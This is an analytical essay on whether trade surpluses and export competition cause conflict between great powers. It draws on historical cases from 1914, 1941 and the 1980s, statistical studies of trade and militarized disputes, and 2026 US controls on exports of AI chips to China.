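Food was another economic motive. Britain and, to a lesser extent, Germany depended on imported food, and Germany's came largely through the North Sea. In *Free trade and war*, Milanovic reviews Avner Offer's history of British plans between 1905 and 1914 to starve Germany by blockade. A German navy could protect Germany's imports, but the British saw it as a threat to their own. The two governments discussed limiting their fleets in 1912, when the British war minister Richard Haldane visited Berlin. According to 1914-1918-online, neither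 side would accept a disadvantage, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz could block any deal. More foreign customers for steel would not have settled this dispute, because it was about supplies each country needed to survive.

### Japan from the silk slump to the oil embargo

In the late 1920s Japan's main export was raw silk, and Americans bought most of it. The Depression ruined that trade. Japan's exports fell by nearly half in value between 1929 and 1931, and the millions of farm families who raised silkworms lost much of their income. The American tariff of 1930 hurt other Japanese goods, but raw silk still entered the United States duty-free, and silk sales fell mainly because Americans had become poorer.

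In September 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria blew up a section of railway, blamed the Chinese, and began to conquer the region without permission from Tokyo. Planners such as Ishiwara Kanji had wanted Manchuria since before the Depression, because they had concluded from Germany's defeat in 1918 that a country without its own coal, iron and food could not win a long war. Hardship at home made the conquest popular and weakened civilian governments, but most foreign restrictions on Japanese exports came after the invasion.

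Those restrictions were a response to a boom in Japanese exports. Japan left the gold standard in December 1931, and within a year the yen had lost more than half its value against the dollar. By 1933 Japan was selling more cotton cloth abroad than Britain, which had led the industry for over a century. India, then under British rule, raised its duty on foreign cotton cloth to 75%, and in 1934 Britain set quotas on Japanese textiles in many of its other colonies. The Dutch restricted imports into what is now Indonesia. As the surplus thesis predicts, cheap exports had damaged a rival's industry and led it to close its markets.

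But the two sides settled the cloth dispute itself by bargaining. Under a 1934 agreement, India cut its duty to 50% and admitted up to 400 million yards of Japanese cloth a year, with the amount depending on how much Indian raw cotton Japan bought. Japan also found other customers, and its total exports kept growing until 1937.

By then Japan no longer had a glut. Finance Minister Takahashi Korekiyo had revived demand with government borrowing, much of it for the military. After he tried to slow military spending, army officers murdered him in February 1936. Rearmament then used up so much metal, fuel and machinery that Japan struggled to pay for its imports. The empire gave Japan a protected market, but its growing sales to Manchuria earned yen, and Japan remained short of the dollars it needed to buy oil from American suppliers.

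The war with China that began in 1937 increased this dependence. The United States let its trade treaty with Japan lapse in January 1940 and restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal later that year. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japanese assets, and Britain and the Dutch took similar measures. American officials then refused to release money for oil. Japan had been getting about 80% of its oil from the United States and had perhaps two years' supply in storage, or less if it fought. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while it seized the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

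Three pressures were at work, and they explain different things:

| Pressure on Japan | What it helps explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Closed export markets | Popular support for a trading bloc in Asia | Manchuria, which Japan invaded before most of the quotas |
| Denied oil and metals | Why Japan attacked in late 1941, and why it went south | Why the United States imposed the embargo |
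| The army's own aims | Manchuria, the war in China and the refusal to leave | Why war with the United States came when it did |

The United States cut off Japan's oil because Japan was expanding, so the embargo cannot explain the earlier conquests. Japan could probably have regained its oil by withdrawing from Indochina and China, but the army would not accept that. Still, the embargo left Japan with limited time to decide how to resolve a long dispute. Copeland puts much more weight on Japan's fear of losing its trade than on the army's ambitions. The evidence allows for both, since Japanese leaders feared the loss of oil so much partly because they meant to keep fighting in China.

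The quotas on cloth never created such a deadline, whereas no other supplier could replace American oil in time.

### The United States and Japan in the 1980s

Forty years later, Japan had a large trade surplus with the United States, which grew from about $10 billion in 1980 to $56 billion in 1987. American drivers had turned to small Japanese cars after the oil shock of 1979, and American carmakers laid off hundreds of thousands of workers. In 1981 Japan accepted a "voluntary" limit of 1.68 million car exports a year to the United States, to avoid harsher restrictions from Congress. Under the limit, Japanese companies sent more expensive models and raised their prices. They also built factories in Ohio, Tennessee and other states, so American workers and politicians came to depend on their success.

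The chip dispute was closer to today's quarrels. Japanese companies had built memory-chip plants faster than demand grew, and when prices collapsed in 1985, Intel and most other American makers stopped making memory chips. In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips below cost in the United States and other countries. A side letter recorded the expectation that foreign firms would win 20% of the Japanese market within five years, about double their share at the time. In 1987 President Ronald Reagan decided that Japan was not honoring the agreement and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics.

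The agreement made memory chips more expensive, which hurt American computer makers and increased Japanese chipmakers' profits. The higher prices also helped South Korea's Samsung enter the business. The foreign share of the Japanese market did pass 20% in late 1992. By then the United States and Japan had renewed the agreement, and much of the anger had faded.

Officials treated trade as a security matter in this case too. Pentagon advisers warned in 1987 that American weapons would soon depend on foreign chips, and the government began to fund Sematech, a research group of American chipmakers. Fujitsu dropped a plan to buy the chipmaker Fairchild after officials objected. That summer, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, because a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

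Despite the glut, the export drive, damaged industries, trade barriers and security fears, neither government threatened the other with force, and the two countries are still allies. Some observers had expected armed conflict. *The Coming War with Japan* (1991), by George Friedman and Meredith LeBard, argued that the alliance would not survive the end of the Soviet threat. Japan would then need its own navy to secure raw materials and markets, and would clash with the United States in the Pacific.

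The US-Japan alliance probably explains much of this. American troops were stationed in Japan, and the United States had promised to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Japan had renounced war in its postwar constitution and spent only about 1% of its output on defense. It could hardly fight the country that protected it, and its dependence made it more willing to accept export limits that it might have refused if it had had to defend itself.

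The alliance between the United States and Japan seems to have rested on more than fear of the Soviet Union. It outlasted the Soviet collapse in 1991, even though the two countries kept quarreling over trade. In 1995 the United States threatened 100% tariffs on Japanese luxury cars, and the two governments settled hours before the deadline. Their security treaty was still in force, so this episode cannot show how the dispute would have ended without it.

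Japan's economy also stalled after its stock and property markets crashed in the early 1990s, so Americans stopped worrying that it would overtake them. The alliance and the slump both favored peace, and one case is not enough to tell how much each contributed. The trade balance explains little, because the American deficit with Japan was about $66 billion in 1994, higher than at the height of the panic in 1987. The export limits had changed which goods Japan sold and where it made them, but had not removed its surplus.

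### The United States and China now

| | Britain and Germany before 1914 | Japan and the Western powers in the 1930s | United States and Japan in the 1980s | United States and China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter has a large goods surplus | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Importer restricts its market | No, Britain stayed open | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Threat to cut off vital supplies | Yes, food | Yes, oil | No | Yes, from both sides |
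| Alliance between the two | No | No | Yes | No |
| Exporter catching up quickly | Yes | In part | Yes, until about 1990 | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | None | None | American only | Both countries |

The US-China trade dispute most resembles the one with Japan in the 1980s, with complaints about cars and chips followed by tariffs, deadlines and talks. But the two things that did most to contain that dispute are missing. China does not depend on American military protection as Japan did, so Washington has less leverage and Beijing has more freedom to retaliate. Chinese carmakers also cannot easily move production to the United States, as Honda did in Ohio, because US rules issued in January 2025 bar Chinese-controlled companies from selling internet-connected cars in the country, even cars they build there.

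The years before 1914 are a better guide to the power shift. Brunnermeier, Doshi and James (2018) note in *Beijing's Bismarckian Ghosts* that Germany's economy was 67% of the size of Britain's in 1871 and larger by 1908. China's economy, adjusted for price differences, was a quarter of the size of America's in 1990 and passed it in 2014. In both cases the older power felt cheated by state-backed competitors, and the newer one feared that its rival would hold it back. Their comparison of American and British tariffs is weaker, because British voters had rejected protection in 1906.

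Brunnermeier and colleagues also describe a dispute over radio that is closer to the contest over AI than anything in the history of steel. The Marconi company, with British support, would not let its operators exchange messages with users of other equipment. Germany merged its two radio efforts into a national champion, Telefunken, which sold equipment in South America and Africa. At an international conference, Germany then got the great powers to ban Marconi's policy. The rivals eventually shared the market under common rules, though Britain still cut Germany's cables when war broke out.

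The investment rivalry that Hauner and colleagues studied has no close counterpart yet, and they doubt that their model applies directly to the present. The model would become more relevant if the owners of AI companies invested their profits in data centers in unstable countries. Even then, the owners' governments might cooperate to protect those investments, as Venezuela's creditors did.

The most worrying parallel is with Japan in 1941, because the United States and China can now each cut off supplies the other can't quickly replace. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which are metals used in many motors and weapons. Neither measure is as drastic as the oil embargo on Japan. A country can run its factories and its army on older chips, whereas Japan's fleet could not sail without fuel. China also buys its oil from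 many countries. And the Communist Party firmly controls the army, so officers are unlikely to start a war on their own, as Japanese officers did in Manchuria.

In *Economic Openness and Great Power Competition*, Lake expects economic and military competition between the United States and China unless both governments resist domestic industries that want protection at home and exclusive markets abroad. Great powers in the past raced for such privileges and divided the world into closed blocs. China has not been shut out in this way, and it still sells in Europe, Southeast Asia and Latin America when Americans buy less. If those markets also closed, its exporters would be in roughly the position of Japan's cotton mills in 1934, but with far more to sell.

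## What statistical studies of trade and war find

Historians study cases like 1914 and 1941 because a war followed, so these cases cannot show how often trade rivalry leads to fighting. Political scientists and economists have tried to measure this by comparing all pairs of states, including the many that compete for customers for decades without fighting.

### How the studies work

Each observation is one pair of states in one year. France and Italy in 1975 is one observation, and France and Italy in 1976 is another. For each one, researchers record whether the two had a militarized dispute, how much they traded, and other things that could affect the risk, such as distance, alliances, relative power and form of government. They then estimate an equation like this one:

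ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × trade + c × controls

Here p is the chance of a dispute that year. If b is negative, pairs that trade more have fewer disputes than otherwise similar pairs. With b = −0.2, for example, one more unit of trade multiplies the odds of a dispute by e^−0.2, or about 0.82.

Most of these studies use dispute records from the Correlates of War project, an academic database that grades hostility from 1 (no military action) to 5 (a war with at least 1,000 military deaths). There have been fewer than 100 such wars between states since 1815, too few for reliable statistics, so researchers usually count smaller clashes too. *Make Trade not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2007) counted displays of force (such as troop movements), uses of force (such as blockades) and wars from 1950 to 2000. It found 2,390 in 536,381 yearly observations, a rate of 0.45%.

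Wars make up 19% of those 2,390 cases, but this overstates how many wars there were, because a war of ten states against two counts as 20 warring pairs in each year it lasts. Most of the evidence therefore concerns lesser incidents, such as border violations, whose causes may differ from those of a major war.

Because disputes are so rare, a large proportional increase can leave the risk small. Suppose that an average pair has a dispute in 4 years out of every 1,000:

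| Change in yearly risk | Disputes per 1,000 years | Chance of at least one dispute in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7.7% |
| Up 20% | 4.8 | 9.2% |
| Up 50% | 6 | 11.3% |
| Up 150% | 10 | 18.2% |

If one dispute in 20 became a war, even the risk in the last row would mean only about a 1% chance of war in 20 years. But the starting risk differs greatly between pairs of states. For two hostile states with a 10% risk of a dispute each year, a 50% increase would raise that risk to 15%.

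### Whether trading partners fight less

John Oneal and Bruce Russett did the most to build the statistical case that trade reduces conflict. In 1997 they reported that between 1950 and 1985, states whose economies depended more on trade with each other had fewer disputes. They later extended the data back to 1885 and found the same. But Katherine Barbieri, who studied 1870 to 1938, found that closer trade ties made disputes more likely.

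They disagreed partly because they measured dependence differently. Oneal and Russett divided a country's trade with its partner by the country's national output, while Barbieri divided it by the country's total trade. Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, showed how the two are related:

share of total trade = (trade with partner / output) ÷ (total trade / output)

The difference is easy to see with two imaginary countries:

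| | Open economy | Closed economy |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total trade | 500 | 100 |
| Trade with partner | 50 | 50 |
| Dependence by Oneal and Russett's measure | 5% | 5% |
| Dependence by Barbieri's measure | 10% | 50% |

Both countries would lose the same amount of trade in a war with the partner, but the closed economy looks five times as dependent by Barbieri's measure. If closed economies fight more for some other reason, her measure could make trade look dangerous. Gartzke and Li concluded that the choice of measure was enough to explain the conflicting results. In *Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical Studies of Interstate Conflict*, Hegre (2005) found their formula very useful but objected that some of their conclusions hold only under very restrictive assumptions.

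Conflict also affects trade, which was a harder problem for Oneal and Russett. In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny jointly estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. If so, trading partners look peaceful only because countries in conflict trade less with each other.

Other research supports the first half of that finding. *Butterfly effects in global trade*, which uses 60 years of data, found that border disputes and militarized disputes both reduce trade between the countries involved. Martin and colleagues estimated an immediate drop of 20% to 38%, depending on the method, and found that some of it lasted at least ten years.

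Håvard Hegre replied with Oneal and Russett in 2010 that Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny had not properly accounted for distance and the size of countries. Neighbors trade more than distant countries do, but they also have more to fight about. The invented figures below show how this can hide a benefit of trade:

| | Yearly observations | Disputes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors, heavy trade | 800 | 24 | 3% |
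| Neighbors, light trade | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Distant countries, heavy trade | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Distant countries, light trade | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| All pairs, heavy trade | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |
| All pairs, light trade | 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% |

Pairs of countries that trade heavily with each other fight more overall than pairs that trade little, because most of them are neighbors, and neighbors fight more. But heavy traders fight less than light traders when neighbors are compared with neighbors and distant countries with distant countries. After controlling for distance and size, Hegre, Oneal and Russett found that trade reduced conflict and conflict reduced trade. Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri did not control for distance, which weakens her result.

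*Trade and Peace Revisited* (Kim, 2023) describes estimates of trade's effect on conflict as highly sensitive to how researchers set up the equation. Kim found that trade reduced conflict after accounting for lasting differences between pairs of countries and for the tendency of conflicts to continue from one year to the next. The studies that deal best with distance and reverse causation mostly find that trade reduces conflict, but they disagree too much to give a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

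In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke used data from 1950 to 1992 and found that countries with fewer restrictions on moving money across their borders had fewer disputes. After he accounted for these restrictions, trade had no clear effect of its own. He argued that researchers had been studying the wrong kind of economic tie. His results fit the theory that investors restrain governments by withdrawing their money in a crisis. Gartzke rated each pair of countries by its less open member, which for the United States and China is China. Because China still controls capital flows, his finding gives little reason to expect fewer disputes between the two.

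### Trade with everyone else

If trade makes war less likely, the great expansion of world trade since 1945 should have noticeably reduced conflict. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, points out that the number of militarized disputes has not decreased. But there are also many more states, so the same number of disputes would mean a much lower risk for each pair of states. There are 2,775 possible pairs among 75 states and 17,955 among 190.

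Martin and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that trade with a rival and trade with the rest of the world have opposite effects. In their model, two governments in a dispute bargain without knowing exactly how well the other would do in a war. In simplified form, the chance that they fail to agree is

chance of escalation = 1 − (L / V)²

where V measures their uncertainty and L is what they expect to lose from war. That loss is

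L = D + b × m − c × M

D is the damage to production, m is imports from the rival, and M is imports from everyone else, all as percentages of output. The term b is positive because war makes it more expensive to trade with the enemy. The term c is positive if war with one country barely disturbs trade with others. In that case, a country that buys many of its goods from third countries suffers less when war damages its own and its rival's factories.

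With invented values of D = 12%, b = 0.1, c = 0.02 and V = 20%, the model gives these results:

| Imports from the rival | Imports from everyone else | Loss from war | Chance of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 12.1% | 63% |
| 20% | 20% | 13.6% | 54% |
| 5% | 60% | 11.3% | 68% |
| 10% | 60% | 11.8% | 65% |

Trade with the rival is twice as high in the last row as in the first, but the chance of escalation is also higher because trade with everyone else has tripled.

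The data from 1950 to 2000 supported the predictions, including when Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with its own past. They estimated that 30 years of globalization had raised the risk of conflict by about 20% for countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart. With the invented rates in the table above, that would be an increase from 4 to 4.8 disputes per 1,000 years. For countries farther apart, the overall effect was very small.

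Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometers apart, so the 20% figure does not apply to them. It is more relevant to China's disputes with its neighbors, which could draw in the United States. The model also implies that if two coalitions include every country, more trade between them lowers the risk of a world war, because neither has outsiders to buy from. By the same reasoning, trade agreements within a region make war there less likely but may increase the risk of conflict with other regions. If the United States and China each move their supply chains to friendly countries, they will have less to lose by fighting each other.

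### What war costs in lost trade

In *Trade policy in the shadow of war*, Thoenig (2024) found only one earlier attempt, by Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor, to compare the trade lost in wars with the deaths and destruction. Their data run from 1870 to 1997 and include both world wars. Trade between warring countries fell by 85%, and trade between warring and neutral countries fell by 12%. Trade took about ten years to recover.

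Glick and Taylor estimate that the Second World War permanently cost the average country that fought in it 6.6% of its output a year. Lost trade cost another 2.5%, which Thoenig calculates increased the cost of the war by roughly a third. That added cost is large enough to matter to a government undecided about going to war, but not if the war would be nuclear.

Smaller conflicts disrupt trade less. Thoenig cites research on Ukraine, which sent 25.7% of its exports to Russia in 2012 and 9.9% in 2016, after Russia had seized Crimea and fighting had begun in the east. Even then, Russia was still Ukraine's largest trading partner. Their trade may have failed to prevent the war because Russia had a much larger economy and therefore less to lose than Ukraine.

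Thoenig developed a way to estimate such losses in advance. It combines a bargaining model like the one above with a standard model of trade, and requires only each country's peacetime trade shares and a few assumptions about how easily buyers switch suppliers. Thoenig applied it to Russia and Ukraine and to China and the United States, but cautions that the estimates are not definitive. In the model, importing a lot from a rival gives both sides a reason to avoid war, but exposes the importer to large losses if war breaks out anyway. Finding other suppliers reduces those losses but makes war more likely.

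This dilemma applies to American efforts to depend less on Chinese minerals and to Chinese efforts to do without American chips. Each government can reasonably call its policy defensive. Yet if both succeed, a crisis will hurt them less, and each may be less willing to compromise.

### Countries that sell the same goods

Most of this research concerns trade between two countries, but the surplus thesis is mainly about countries competing for customers in other countries. *From Economic Competition to Military Combat* (Chatagnier and Kavaklı, 2017) is the most direct test of whether such competition leads to conflict. Using trade data from 1962 to 2000, it found that countries with similar exports were generally more likely to fight.

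To measure export similarity, they divided each country's exports into nearly 1,300 categories and calculated the correlation between the two countries' lists. A correlation of 1 means that the countries export everything in the same proportions, and a negative one means that each tends to specialize in what the other does not sell. Here are three imaginary countries with only five products:

| Share of exports | Country A | Country B | Country C |
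|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Chips | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| Clothing | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Oil | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Wheat | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Correlation with A | 1 | 0.88 | −0.73 |

Countries A and B compete for the same buyers, while A and C could easily supply each other. On this evidence, A and B would be more likely to have a dispute than A and C.

The result held after Chatagnier and Kavaklı accounted for trade between the two countries and their membership in international economic institutions, and after numerous changes to the method. According to Bocconi University, where Kavaklı was teaching, it also did not depend on the countries' form of government, balance of power, distance or level of development. The effect was stronger for manufactured goods than for farm products and minerals, which counts against the idea that countries with similar exports had disputes because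 they wanted the same oil fields or fishing grounds.

The size of the effect is less clear. Bocconi University reports that similar exports raise the chance of some kind of conflict from 10% to 25%, but doesn't give the period. These cannot be yearly risks for an average pair of countries, because 10% is more than 20 times the rate that Martin and colleagues found. One possible reading is that they cover about 23 years, over which a yearly risk of 0.45% would add up to about 10%, and a yearly risk of about 1.2% would add up to 25%. That increase would be large compared with other findings in this literature, though most of the resulting disputes would still stop well short of war.

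Chatagnier and Kavaklı think lobbying explains most of the effect. An industry that faces a foreign competitor persuades its government to use foreign policy against that competitor's country. The industry benefits, while the harm from the conflict falls on the whole country. Hobson and Schumpeter believed something similar about trusts and cartels. But the historical cases give this explanation little support, since British manufacturers before 1914 and American chipmakers in the 1980s mostly wanted protection from imports, not war.

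Another possible explanation is that export similarity reflects a change in power. A country that catches up with the leading economy begins to make the same advanced products and can usually afford a stronger military. The leading power may then feel threatened even if its companies never ask for help. Controlling for the balance of power in a given year would not fully solve this problem, because governments also react to how they expect it to change.

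Export similarity also differs from overcapacity. Correlation ignores how much a country sells in total, so if country B doubled its exports of every product, its similarity to A would still be 0.88. Two countries can have very similar exports even when their trade is balanced and their factories have little spare capacity. The finding therefore supports the claim that competition for markets creates friction, but not that overcapacity causes it.

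Flores, in *Trade Patterns as a Source of Militarized Conflict*, found that conflict was more likely between countries that competed as exporters in third markets. Flores counted military actions that one government took against another, a measure that allows for degrees of hostility and for cases in which one side does most of the fighting. The results were preliminary, but they agree with Chatagnier and Kavaklı's even though the two studies measured both conflict and competition differently.

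Similar countries can also be good customers for each other. France and Germany, for example, both export cars and buy many of each other's. Flores cites a study by Timothy Peterson and Cameron Thies that found less conflict between countries that trade similar goods with each other. So the risk of conflict may be highest between two countries that compete in every other market but buy little from each other, as Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov's model of arming also implies.

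### A better measure of competition

Kim, Liao and Imai, in *Measuring Trade Profile with Granular Product-level Data*, argue that Chatagnier and Kavaklı's measure exaggerates competition. Most countries export nothing in most product categories, so two countries can look similar because of the products neither exports. The measure also does not account for who buys the exports, so two countries can get a high score even if they never sell to the same buyer.

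Kim and colleagues instead used a computer to sort pairs of countries by what they trade. The simplest version has three groups: pairs that trade very little, pairs that exchange different goods, such as ore for machinery, and pairs that exchange similar goods. Two countries compete over a customer if they both have the same type of trade with it, unless that type is very little trade. Larger customers count for more. Suppose two exporters share three customers, which account for 50%, 30% and 20% of their trade. If they compete over the first and third, their score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

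The two methods can give very different results. By Chatagnier and Kavaklı's measure, Qatar and Libya were almost perfect competitors from 1962 to 1995 and slightly less so afterward. Kim and colleagues found that competition between the two countries was low in 1968, at about 0.25, and had risen to about 0.75 by 1998. Across all pairs of countries, changes over time in one measure were, on average, uncorrelated with changes in the other.

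The new measure is not always better. Oil has a world price, so if Libya pumps more, Qatar earns less whether or not they share any customers. The same is true of standard memory chips. The older measure may therefore describe competition in these products better, while the new one suits products such as trains or telephone networks, where suppliers compete for particular contracts. The three-group version is also rather coarse. Among countries with data for the whole period, it ranked Canada, France and Denmark as China's closest competitors in 2014.

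Kim and colleagues used their measure to recheck a well-known earlier finding that countries were more likely to sign investment treaties when their trade competitors had done so. With the new measure, that effect disappeared. This shows how much a result can depend on the definition of competition. It does not refute Chatagnier and Kavaklı's result on conflict, which used a different measure from the earlier treaty study. Nobody appears to have repeated the conflict study with the new measure, so the link between similar exports and conflict is plausible but needs another test.

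### Hostility toward the seller

Most studies add imports and exports together and so cannot detect any effect of a trade surplus. Flores, in *Love the buyer and loathe the seller*, separated them and found that countries were more peaceful toward those that bought their goods and more hostile toward those that sold to them. Flores concluded that governments seeking peaceful relations should encourage balanced trade, not just more trade.

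Suppose that China sells the United States goods worth $300 billion and buys goods worth $100 billion. Flores's finding implies that the $300 billion in Chinese exports makes China less hostile toward the United States and the United States more hostile toward China. This suggests that the greater danger comes from the country with the deficit, whereas Hobson and Lenin expected the country with the surplus to become aggressive as it looked for outlets. Flores's finding fits the events of 2026 better than Hobson's theory does, since Washington has been the one proposing new tariffs over China's surplus.

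The pattern could also arise if importers are hostile because they depend on a supplier they do not trust, as Japan depended on the United States for oil, rather than because they have lost jobs to imports. Flores mentions powerful countries' interest in regions that produce strategic resources, especially the Middle East. These results would not distinguish an oil importer that intervenes in the Persian Gulf from a car importer that resents foreign competition, but more balanced trade would calm the oil importer much less than the car importer.

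The type of product matters too. Flores's literature review in *Trade Patterns* cites Cullen Goenner's finding that trade in energy, metals other than iron, and electronics was associated with more conflict, while trade in chemicals and arms was associated with less. Han Dorussen found that trade in clothing and machinery reduced conflict but found no such effect for electronics. Both results predate the age of AI chips, but they give little reason to expect trade in chips to promote peace as much as trade in clothing does.

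### Trade that builds military power

Zeng (2024), in *Microchips and sneakers*, explains why it might matter which products countries trade. Trade gives both countries something to lose in a conflict, but it also makes them richer, and some goods help a country build weapons. A country that has become stronger may accept a temporary loss of trade for a permanent gain. If a conflict costs it $30 billion in trade but wins territory worth $3 billion a year, the territory makes up for the loss in ten years, leaving aside the cost of the fighting. A promise not to do this is hard to believe, for the reason Fearon gave about rising states.

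In Zeng's theory, whether trade promotes peace depends on how well each country can turn the gains from trade into military power. This ability matters less if one country is overwhelmingly stronger than the other. If the gap is smaller, trade in strategic goods promotes peace as long as the weaker country is relatively bad at using it for military purposes, but the benefit can disappear as that country gets better at it. Zeng measured this ability from countries' positions in the strategic goods trade network, and the results supported the theory.

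Zeng's leading example is the United States and China. Compared with 1980, their trade was 3.6 times as large in 1990 and more than 100 times as large by 2010. Yet their relations deteriorated as China became better able to turn commercial technology into military strength. If trade worked only by giving countries something to lose, relations should have kept improving. But this is only one pair of countries, and their relations might have been even worse with less trade.

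Advanced AI chips are an extreme case of what Zeng describes, since the same chip can run a shopping website or help design weapons. The theory implies that selling them to China would do less for peace than selling soybeans or airliners. But stopping the sales would not necessarily make war less likely, because China would also have less to lose from one.

None of these studies includes a case much like the present one. Chatagnier and Kavaklı's data end in 2000, a year before China joined the World Trade Organization and long before it competed with the United States in cars and AI. The closest thing to a war between major nuclear powers in those years was the 1969 border fighting between China and the Soviet Union, which had little to do with export markets. Researchers updating this work for AI will also need new data, because customs records list the chips a country buys but not the computing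 power it rents from data centers abroad.

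## Chip export controls and the contest for AI market share

The surplus thesis describes governments that want to sell. An export control is a refusal to sell, and with AI the United States is doing both. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies that it will help to sell American AI abroad. That same week, one of its agencies published a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced American chips in other countries. The press release for the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the government in a single sentence to spreading American technology around the world and to protecting it from misuse. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term federal agencies now use for AI, under an executive order.)

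Compute export controls are legal limits on selling named countries advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, or access to the chips. They make sense mainly in terms of relative power, since a country with a glut of chips would not turn customers away. The sales campaign looks closer to what Hobson described, since officials are helping companies win foreign orders. But American chip companies have no surplus to get rid of. To sell certain chips to China, they must show that the sale will not reduce the supply to American customers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and a government worried about unsold chips would not set that condition.

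Business has influenced the policy, though not in the direction Hobson expected. Jensen Huang, then head of the American chip designer Nvidia, lobbied Washington for months to let the company sell more to China. In Hung's account, American companies did much the same in the 1990s and 2000s. The commercial peace may also explain part of the policy, because Trump offered China better chips after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025.

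### What China may buy and what it gets

In October 2022 the United States began to require export licenses for chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, and for the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections. New rules in October 2023 covered those as well, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In January 2026 the administration also opened the way for sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

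Washington used to refuse almost every application to sell China the H200 or its competitor, AMD's MI325X. It now judges applications case by case. Chinese buyers must have procedures for screening their customers, and the chips have to pass independent testing in the United States. The chips also go through the United States on their way to China so that the government can collect a 25% tariff.

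The November rule closes a gap in these licenses. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent one over the internet, for example in Malaysia. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a data center anywhere in the world needs a license if it supplies a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

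| What a Chinese company wants | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 or MI325X chips | License, case by case, with security conditions |
| Faster chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series | License, and the January easing did not cover these |
| A large amount of rented computing power abroad | License, case by case |
| Rented computing power to recommend products or posts | No license under the November rule |

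The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report what they ship. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or stop serving them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule came out.

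The number of chips licensed for sale to China is a poor guide to how many it has received. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Washington approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) explains that the figures became public in November, when Mast, the committee's chairman, released normally confidential records. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent could each buy 150,000 chips, including those bought by their subsidiaries. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that some of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing.

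But the records marked all these chips "Approved, not shipped". In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

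Beijing has held back many of the chips that Washington was willing to sell. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August, but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and AsiaOne reports that some 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would mean a price of $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the usual price. Either the reported stockpile is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales.

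Chips also reach China illegally. SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is about a million chips, more than Washington had approved by May.

### Whether to deny chips or sell them

Americans who favor denial want to keep Chinese developers short of the computing power needed to train models and run them for customers. The bureau says it is concerned that advanced AI could help China design weapons, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. The best evidence that denial has some effect comes from the research firm Rhodium Group, where Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) find in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that the controls keep China's total AI computing power well below America's. China's leading AI developers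 have repeatedly called the shortage a central obstacle. They may exaggerate it to win state support, but their use of smuggled and rented chips suggests that it is real.

However, a shortage of chips has not kept Chinese models far behind. Goujon and colleagues rate China and the advanced democracies as equal in AI models, counting both how capable the models are and how widely people use them. In August they expected that within months China would match Mythos, an American model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A lead of a few months matters little in most industries, but it could matter a great deal if AI speeds up its own development. Much of the argument for denying China chips now rests on that possibility.

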